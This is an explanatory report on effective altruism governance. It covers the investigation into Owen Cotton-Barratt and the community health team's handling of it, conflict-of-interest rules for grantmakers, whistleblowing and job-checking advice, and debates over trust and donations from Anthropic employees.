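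In a comment on the statement by Zabel and colleagues, Wise apologised for not handling the matter better. She said she had paid too little attention to his board seat and his influence over funding and careers. None of the other situations had seemed as serious on its own, but together they formed a pattern she should have taken more seriously. She also said she should have sought more help, given the friendship. Her manager, Nicole Ross, knew only part of the story. Wise had told Toby Ord, who was on the EV UK board in 2021, but she told him because he also worked at FHI, and they discussed reducing the risk there.

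When asked, Wise said the woman had not requested confidentiality and she didn't think they had discussed the possibility, so confidentiality doesn't explain why Wise left the boards out. When someone asked whether Cotton-Barratt would have faced an investigation without TIME's article, Wise said she hoped she would eventually have seen that there was more to do, but might not have.

The case also showed that having one contact person doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a pattern. Wise had heard about several incidents but didn't respond to them as a pattern, and nobody else knew enough to correct her.

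### What the investigation found

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Ross, Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. The two EV boards then agreed their conclusions unanimously, with Ross, a member of the US board, recused. EV published them in January 2024 as *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. The boards found that:

- Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several said his advances had upset them, because of both their frequency and their content.
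- Some of the later incidents happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate.
- He had recused himself in at least one professional context but didn't consistently acknowledge other possible conflicts of interest.
- In at least one case he kept trying to contact someone after being asked to stop. He told the boards that this finding confused him.
- Some women had found it hard to avoid him while this was going on, including one who was staying at his house.

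The boards concluded that he had caused substantial harm and should have foreseen at least some of it. They banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning. After the ban, he would have to appeal to the boards before attending overnight events or joining an EV coworking space.

The boards found that the community health team had handled some reports about him reasonably and others badly, and that its mistakes were unintentional but important. They had no clear evidence that friendship had biased Wise, but they thought the appearance of bias, and the lack of any formal way to hand the case to a colleague, had made her investigation less credible. They also said that there were no rules on when to inform the boards and too few checks on Wise's decisions, and that the team should have sought more information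 from at least one woman. They considered firing or suspending team members but decided that neither the intent nor the impact of the mistakes warranted it.

The public can't check much of this because EV withheld evidence to protect the women's anonymity. EV advised readers to give the findings less weight than they would with the details. The boards were also judging a former board member and their own staff, although outside lawyers had gathered the evidence.

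Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions and said the findings gave a broadly accurate overall impression. He wrote, "I deeply regret my actions, which were wrong and harmful." He said he had handled feelings of attraction poorly and failed to notice how others experienced his behaviour. He thought it was fair to expect him to have known better. He published his views on the individual findings separately and said he expected to avoid romance in the community altogether for a while.

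Wise apologised again. She wished she had asked the women whether she could consult a colleague or hand over the case, and that she had told Cotton-Barratt more clearly what he needed to change.

### Whether to blame one person or the system

In February 2023, a commenter called Kirsten had objected to describing the case as one in which Cotton-Barratt misbehaved and Wise failed to say enough. She argued that CEA should never have depended on one person for something so important, and that it still lacked the right systems. The boards' findings largely support Kirsten, but Wise acknowledged that she could have asked for help without a written rule.

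Chana Messinger, who oversaw the team's internal review, described the changes in January 2024. More than one person now sees most cases, particularly those involving powerful people. The team is more willing to seek further information, to treat a personal tie as a conflict of interest and to involve boards, lawyers or HR. It was also building a system to flag when different caseworkers receive complaints about the same person. Wise thought the most important change was getting more advice from colleagues. In one recent case, two caseworkers wrote down their proposals separately before agreeing on what to do.

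Others worried that the public reaction would stop people reporting. An anonymous woman commenting on the board's statement felt that the community was taking revenge on Cotton-Barratt. She wrote that if she were ever a victim, she would have wanted the response Wise gave in 2021, but now she would be scared to report anything in case people reacted too strongly. Another woman replied that she would never report anything to the community health team now. A year later, a commenter called Vaipan argued the reverse, that members who publicly vouched for Cotton-Barratt's character discouraged women from speaking up.

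These fears are all plausible, and the comments can't show which is most common. But the comments do show a problem with relying mainly on the wishes of the person who complains. The woman who came to Wise in 2021 wanted certain steps and was relieved when Wise took them. Those steps did not protect the women the same man approached later, and the woman could not speak for them.

Conflicts of interest within the institution have proved harder to fix. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community Health & Special Projects*, the team was beginning to consider splitting from CEA in May 2023, but it remains part of the organisation. If someone complains about an EV leader, anyone above the team in the reporting chain, or a major funder of its work, the team now consults CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside second opinion.

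A later case shows that the team may be able to do little about complaints inside CEA. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) wrote that a colleague had circulated a document about her that an outside investigator later judged to be sexual harassment. She had contacted the community health team. As she understood it, the team tried to step in, but CEA told it not to get involved in an HR matter. Senior staff who had received the document then did nothing for about nine months. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologised in March 2026 and said the organisation had made substantial mistakes. Fran mainly criticised CEA's leaders and its HR and legal staff, not Wise's team. She suggested that "perhaps policies aren't the problem," since CEA had already updated its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case.

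## Rules for funders and employers, and how far to rely on trust

In 2023 Wise also worked on rules for whole organisations. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. In April 2023, *Seeking expertise to improve EA organizations* (Wise and Gooen, 2023) announced a project to sort through ideas for reform. Wise worked on it with Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research institute, and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The project took about two person-months, mostly of Wise's time, and included interviews with about 20 people in six countries.

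The three could only advise, and *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* called their results "recommendations, not requirements". They found few clear improvements, because ideas that some thoughtful people liked often seemed harmful to others.

### Conflicts of interest in grantmaking

In *COI policies for grantmakers*, written in July 2023 and published that November, Wise argues that grantmakers need more than an ordinary workplace conflict-of-interest policy, because everyone they know socially may see them as a source of money. An ordinary policy deals with problems such as a manager giving a contract to her brother's company. Wise wants policies to cover full-time, part-time and volunteer grantmakers, as well as regrantors, who hand out a budget on a funder's behalf. She thinks a policy could also help people who, like her, are regularly asked by funders about applicants.

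Some ties call for recusal, while others need only be disclosed to the funder. Wise suggests that disclosure is enough for friends and housemates. For most other ties, she gives funders a list to consider when they write their own rules: relatives, current and past partners, board seats, work for the applicant, debts in either direction and rival projects. The list also includes strong feelings, for instance about someone the grantmaker has often argued with online, and any case where saying no would be awkward.

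Grantmakers may not want to describe their love lives to colleagues. Wise says a funder could let them declare a conflict and step out of the decision without further questions, or could sort conflicts into levels such as "moderate" and "high". A grantmaker who isn't sure whether to step out should ideally be able to ask someone in private. Withholding the details works only if the grantmaker does step out, because otherwise colleagues need to know enough about the relationship to discount her opinion.

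Suppose Priya, who makes AI safety grants at a small fund, receives an application from her housemate Tom. Under Wise's suggestion, Priya should tell her colleagues that she lives with Tom, but she may still take part in the decision. If Tom rents his room from her and would pay the rent out of the grant, she has a financial stake and should probably leave the decision to her colleagues.

The second is from Daniel, whom she stopped dating four months ago. She could say "I have a conflict here", tell colleagues what she knows about his research and leave the vote to them. The fund would then tell Daniel that someone else will decide on his future applications too.

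The third is from Lena, who plans a training course that would compete with one Priya runs. In this case Priya might be too harsh, so recusal would protect the applicant. Wise doesn't give a rule for former partners or rivals, so the fund would need to decide in advance how to handle both. She recommends publishing the policy, which lets applicants notice if a funder breaks it.

Wise advises grantmakers not to date people they have funded, so that nobody starts or stays in a relationship for the sake of future funding.

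### Whether recusal costs too much

Nathan Young disagreed about board seats. He wrote on 10 November 2023 that he had once thought they required recusal, but had since heard that funders outside EA often take seats on the boards of projects they support. A funder that gives a project a lot of money may reasonably want some control. Kaufman replied that this was fine when the funder had placed its own employee on the board. He was thinking of a charity that applies to a fund for the first time and happens to have one of the fund's employees on its board. In such cases he wanted disclosure and often recusal. These are mostly different situations, and a policy could treat them differently.

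A harder dispute concerned the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supports AI safety among other things. One of its members had posted a draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, which Wise links to as an example. The draft treated a current partner, a partner from the past year or a close relative as grounds for recusal. It called only for disclosure if a member lived with an applicant or was a close friend, defined as spending roughly four hours a month together over the past year.

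One commenter found this too lax and wanted recusal for close friends and active collaborators. The drafter replied that recusal would stop good grants. Fund members worked part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each application. Often only one or two of them understood a project well enough to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they recused themselves, the others would have to reject the grant or take their word for it. The drafter preferred to disclose the tie, seek more outside references and let donors judge the results.

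Another commenter saw little downside to recusal, because the recused member could still share information. Wise later suggested the same compromise. But the drafter's objection applies to it, because if Priya's colleagues know nothing about Daniel's field, their votes will mostly reflect her opinion of him. A later internal policy at EA Funds handled this better. By default, a member with a conflict of interest would leave both the discussion and the vote. If nobody else at the fund could assess the application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker, and it would accept the conflicted member's assessment only as a last resort.

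Wise and Gooen (2023), in *Further possible projects on EA reform*, warned that a weak conflict-of-interest policy may lead people to declare conflicts without changing any decisions. They also listed as a possible project a code of conduct for EA leaders, which might rule out sex or romance with people they mentor. They saw no clear way to enforce such a code, and thought a Californian employer probably couldn't legally punish staff for breaking it outside work.

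### When the leader is the problem

Rules also fail when the person in charge controls how they work. Wise (2023), in *Takes from staff at orgs with leadership that went off the rails*, collected advice from about eight people who had worked at, or sat on the boards of, organisations where things went seriously wrong. Some of the organisations were only loosely connected to EA. One organisation had a whistleblowing policy, but staff found it hard to use against the leader, who controlled the process. In another account, the leader settled important matters informally and then took them to a board that approved them without real scrutiny. One leader controlled who talked to whom, so key staff took a long time to learn that others shared their concerns.

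Much of the advice is about getting information to the board without relying on the leader. Boards can survey staff anonymously, receive the results directly, and get to know several key employees. They should also review the leader's performance regularly and keep records, so they are prepared if they have to fire someone. Staff can write down exactly what they think happened, compare notes with colleagues, and find a board member they trust. Contributors also urged staff to be more willing to quit. One had told the board they would leave unless the leader did, and wished they had decided to do so sooner.

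One contributor recommended being formal and cautious about conflicts of interest, while another wanted boards to give conflicts much less weight, and skill more weight, when choosing members.

The commenter Larks pointed out that Wise had chosen cases in which leaders failed. Boards and staff sometimes fail too, and strengthening them could then make things worse. Ben West had seen this happen when an employee was behaving unethically but the chief executive didn't feel able to fire them without a long formal process. The advice draws on about eight contributors and includes no comparison with healthy organisations, so it is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing which safeguards work.

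Wise published a guide to whistleblowing the same day. It recommends that organisations promise in writing not to punish good-faith reports, and that they also avoid informal retaliation. Staff could take a problem to HR, the board, a funder, CEA's community health team, a government agency or a journalist, though some of these steps may break their employer's rules. Reporting internally also has risks. Someone who had investigated corruption outside EA told Wise that a crooked organisation may welcome a report because it then knows whom to fire.

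The law offers limited help. As Wise understood the laws she looked at, they didn't protect volunteers, interns or people who go to the press. They also didn't protect anyone's chances of getting a job elsewhere in the field or, for the most part, of getting grants. A researcher could win a case against an employer and still find that nobody else in a small field wants to hire her. The guide doesn't cover whistleblowing about harmful practices at AI companies.

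### What to check before taking a job

Avoiding a bad employer is easier than reporting one. In March 2022 a friend of Wise's had just joined an organisation working on existential risk, where people expected advanced AI soon. Wise told the friend in *Advice to a new EA org employee* (2022) that the organisation was "not trying to guard you against burnout" and that the friend was responsible for doing so. She also suggested thinking about how past break-ups had gone before deciding how closely to combine work, housing and dating.

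Wise (2024), in *Things to check about a job or internship*, gave fuller advice, partly based on her own experience. As a new graduate she had interned at a religious centre for room, board and $200 a month. A dental check-up used up most of a month's pay, and she discovered that her nine-month internship came with no holiday. Her checks include:

- whether the pay covers rent, tax and medical costs, and what happens if promised funding or a promised promotion never comes
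- whether there is a written agreement on pay, hours, duties and time off (if the employer only promises something aloud, the applicant can confirm it by message)
- who will manage the work, how many people have left recently, and whether the board would step in if something went wrong
- whether the employer arranges a proper work visa or expects people to work on a tourist visa
- for jobs where staff live on site, whether they get their own room and can spend time away from coworkers
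- whether the applicant could afford a flight home at short notice
- what former staff think of the organisation or manager

An experienced EA worker whom Wise quotes adds that applicants should look for references the employer might not want them to hear. Another defends small, informal projects, where they learned a lot and made close friends.

In a comment on the post, Wise gave an example of why questions help, from an article by Ricki Heicklen. In January 2022 Heicklen decided to leave a trading firm for a new cryptocurrency company in the Bahamas that Bankman-Fried had funded. Some details of the job alarmed a family friend who was a lawyer, so Heicklen sent her new employers a few dozen questions. Within hours they told her not to come in the next day, which she later counted as good luck.

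Brad West worried that such caution would steer talented people away from new organisations. He argued that a prestigious employer can usually find someone almost as good, while an underrated project may have nobody else to hire. This is a reasonable argument for taking some risky jobs, but it doesn't conflict much with Wise's list, since someone can check the contract and the visa before joining an unproven project.

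### The argument over a high-trust community

All this checking takes time, and some members feared that EA was becoming too suspicious. In December 2022 an EA Forum member other than Wise published an essay in favour of keeping EA high-trust. They argued that when people stop assuming good conduct, it becomes harder to share resources or delegate spending, work is slowed by approvals and paperwork, and the suspicion demoralises people. They had looked at accusations that members made after FTX and thought these had uncovered, at worst, bad decisions made for good reasons, lapses in judgement and honest disagreements, which they believed more checking wouldn't prevent. They supported occasional checks that take little effort, and accepted that a trusting community will occasionally be deceived.

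Critics replied that checking costs a little all the time, while trust costs almost nothing until someone abuses it, when the loss may be very large. For example, checks that cost $1 million a year and would prevent a $20 million scandal are worth the money if such a scandal would otherwise happen more than once every 20 years. Nobody in the debate could say how often one would. The essay argued that people overestimate the risk just after a disaster. One critic answered that Bankman-Fried had briefly worked at CEA and spoken at its conferences, so he was hardly an outsider. Another pointed out that legal concerns had kept organisations from answering many questions about FTX, so the lack of damning findings proved little. That is a good reply, because the essay relied heavily on how little the inquiries had found.

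Wise recommends more checking than the essay called for, although she doesn't think bad leadership is especially common in EA. Before FTX collapsed, she wrote that her team shouldn't suggest that EA spaces are fully screened and safe. She reminds grantmakers that "Smart, caring people have messed up here before." Her rules therefore make sense even if everyone is honest. An honest grantmaker can overrate a friend's project, and a colleague who doesn't know the friend may notice, so the essay was too quick to say that checks don't help with well-meant mistakes.

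### Why claims about organisations go uncorrected

Wise is also cautious about accusations. On 13 November 2024 she wrote in *Julia_Wise's Quick takes*, her thread of short posts on the EA Forum, that when outsiders make public claims about an organisation, people who know it better often tell her privately that the claims are false. They rarely post a correction, because they would need communications staff to check it and would then have to follow the discussion. She also recalled a board member whose hasty defence of an organisation got at least one fact wrong, which the organisation then had to retract.

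She asked readers to remember that an organisation can have several reasons for not responding to a claim. It may be doing something shady and not want to discuss it. It may be doing what the critic describes, but for reasons that would look fine if people knew them. Or the claim may be wrong, and the organisation either won't spend staff time on a reply or will post one days later, when few people notice.

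Will Aldred replied the same day that Wise was right to remind people of the alternatives but shouldn't accept the situation that makes them necessary. He hoped EA organisations saw themselves as on the same team, whereas a business may owe outsiders little explanation. He argued that an organisation should spend half a day explaining its strategy if that saves other members of the team more than half a day of useful work. He also wanted employers to stop vetting what staff post, which would make corrections quicker, and he thought a helpful comment with an error or two was far better than no comment.

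Aldred's proposal would help readers more. Someone who follows Wise's advice will be slower to condemn an organisation but still won't know whether the claim is true. Most readers don't hear the corrections that Wise hears in private.

### Donations from Anthropic staff

Since late 2025, members have argued about trust in connection with a possible large influx of money from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That came to about $37.8 billion at the company's valuation at the time of $380 billion. The pledges weren't legally binding.

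None of Wise's EA Forum posts from November 2023 to April 2026 is mainly about these donations. She came closest in 2023, when she and Gooen listed a possible investigation team whose work could include checking how donors make their money.

Kaufman helped start the discussion with *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), which argued for donating before the new money arrives. If others will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, donating $100,000 this year instead of next adds about 9% to this year's funds and takes only about 1% from next year's. A week later, Jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) returned to a worry members had raised in early 2022, when FTX money was plentiful, that people were feigning interest in EA causes to get grants. FTX collapsed before the community had worked out how so much money affects people who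 are used to trusting each other.

One commenter on Jenn's post was more concerned about honest organisations that hope for donations. They might avoid criticising AI companies, or stop supporting a pause in AI development, for fear of annoying donors whose wealth depends on those companies. The commenter suggested that organisations publish how much of their money comes from such donors and limit it to a set share of their budgets, and that those doing the most sensitive work on AI refuse major gifts. Wise's rules for grantmakers are meant to stop funders from favouring applicants, so they wouldn't deal with organisations favouring funders.

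Some organisations already had rules on donations. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees. Transformer also had a conflict of interest, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, features in the article.

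ElliotTep, who works at Senterra Funders, warned in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* that if hundreds of charities each pitch to the same busy Anthropic employees, everyone will waste time and some fundraisers will be tempted to hide their real aims or fake friendship. Donors who feel deceived may give less the next year. He advised most charities to apply to funds instead. Anyone who does approach a donor, he wrote, should be open about wanting money and make it easy to refuse. Wise gives senior people similar advice about asking favours, but here the person being asked has the money.

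ElliotTep also disclosed that his employer recommends funds to Anthropic donors. A commenter called abrahamrowe objected that there are few funds and they hold similar views, so following his advice would leave a few dozen people in control of most of the money. Another commenter, Nick, thought the post could be read as a bid to keep competitors away. ElliotTep accepted that his argument suited his job, but said most of the Anthropic staff he had talked to preferred funds because they lacked the time or expertise to choose charities. His disclosure gave readers reason to be careful with his advice, but they still had to rely on his account of what the donors wanted.
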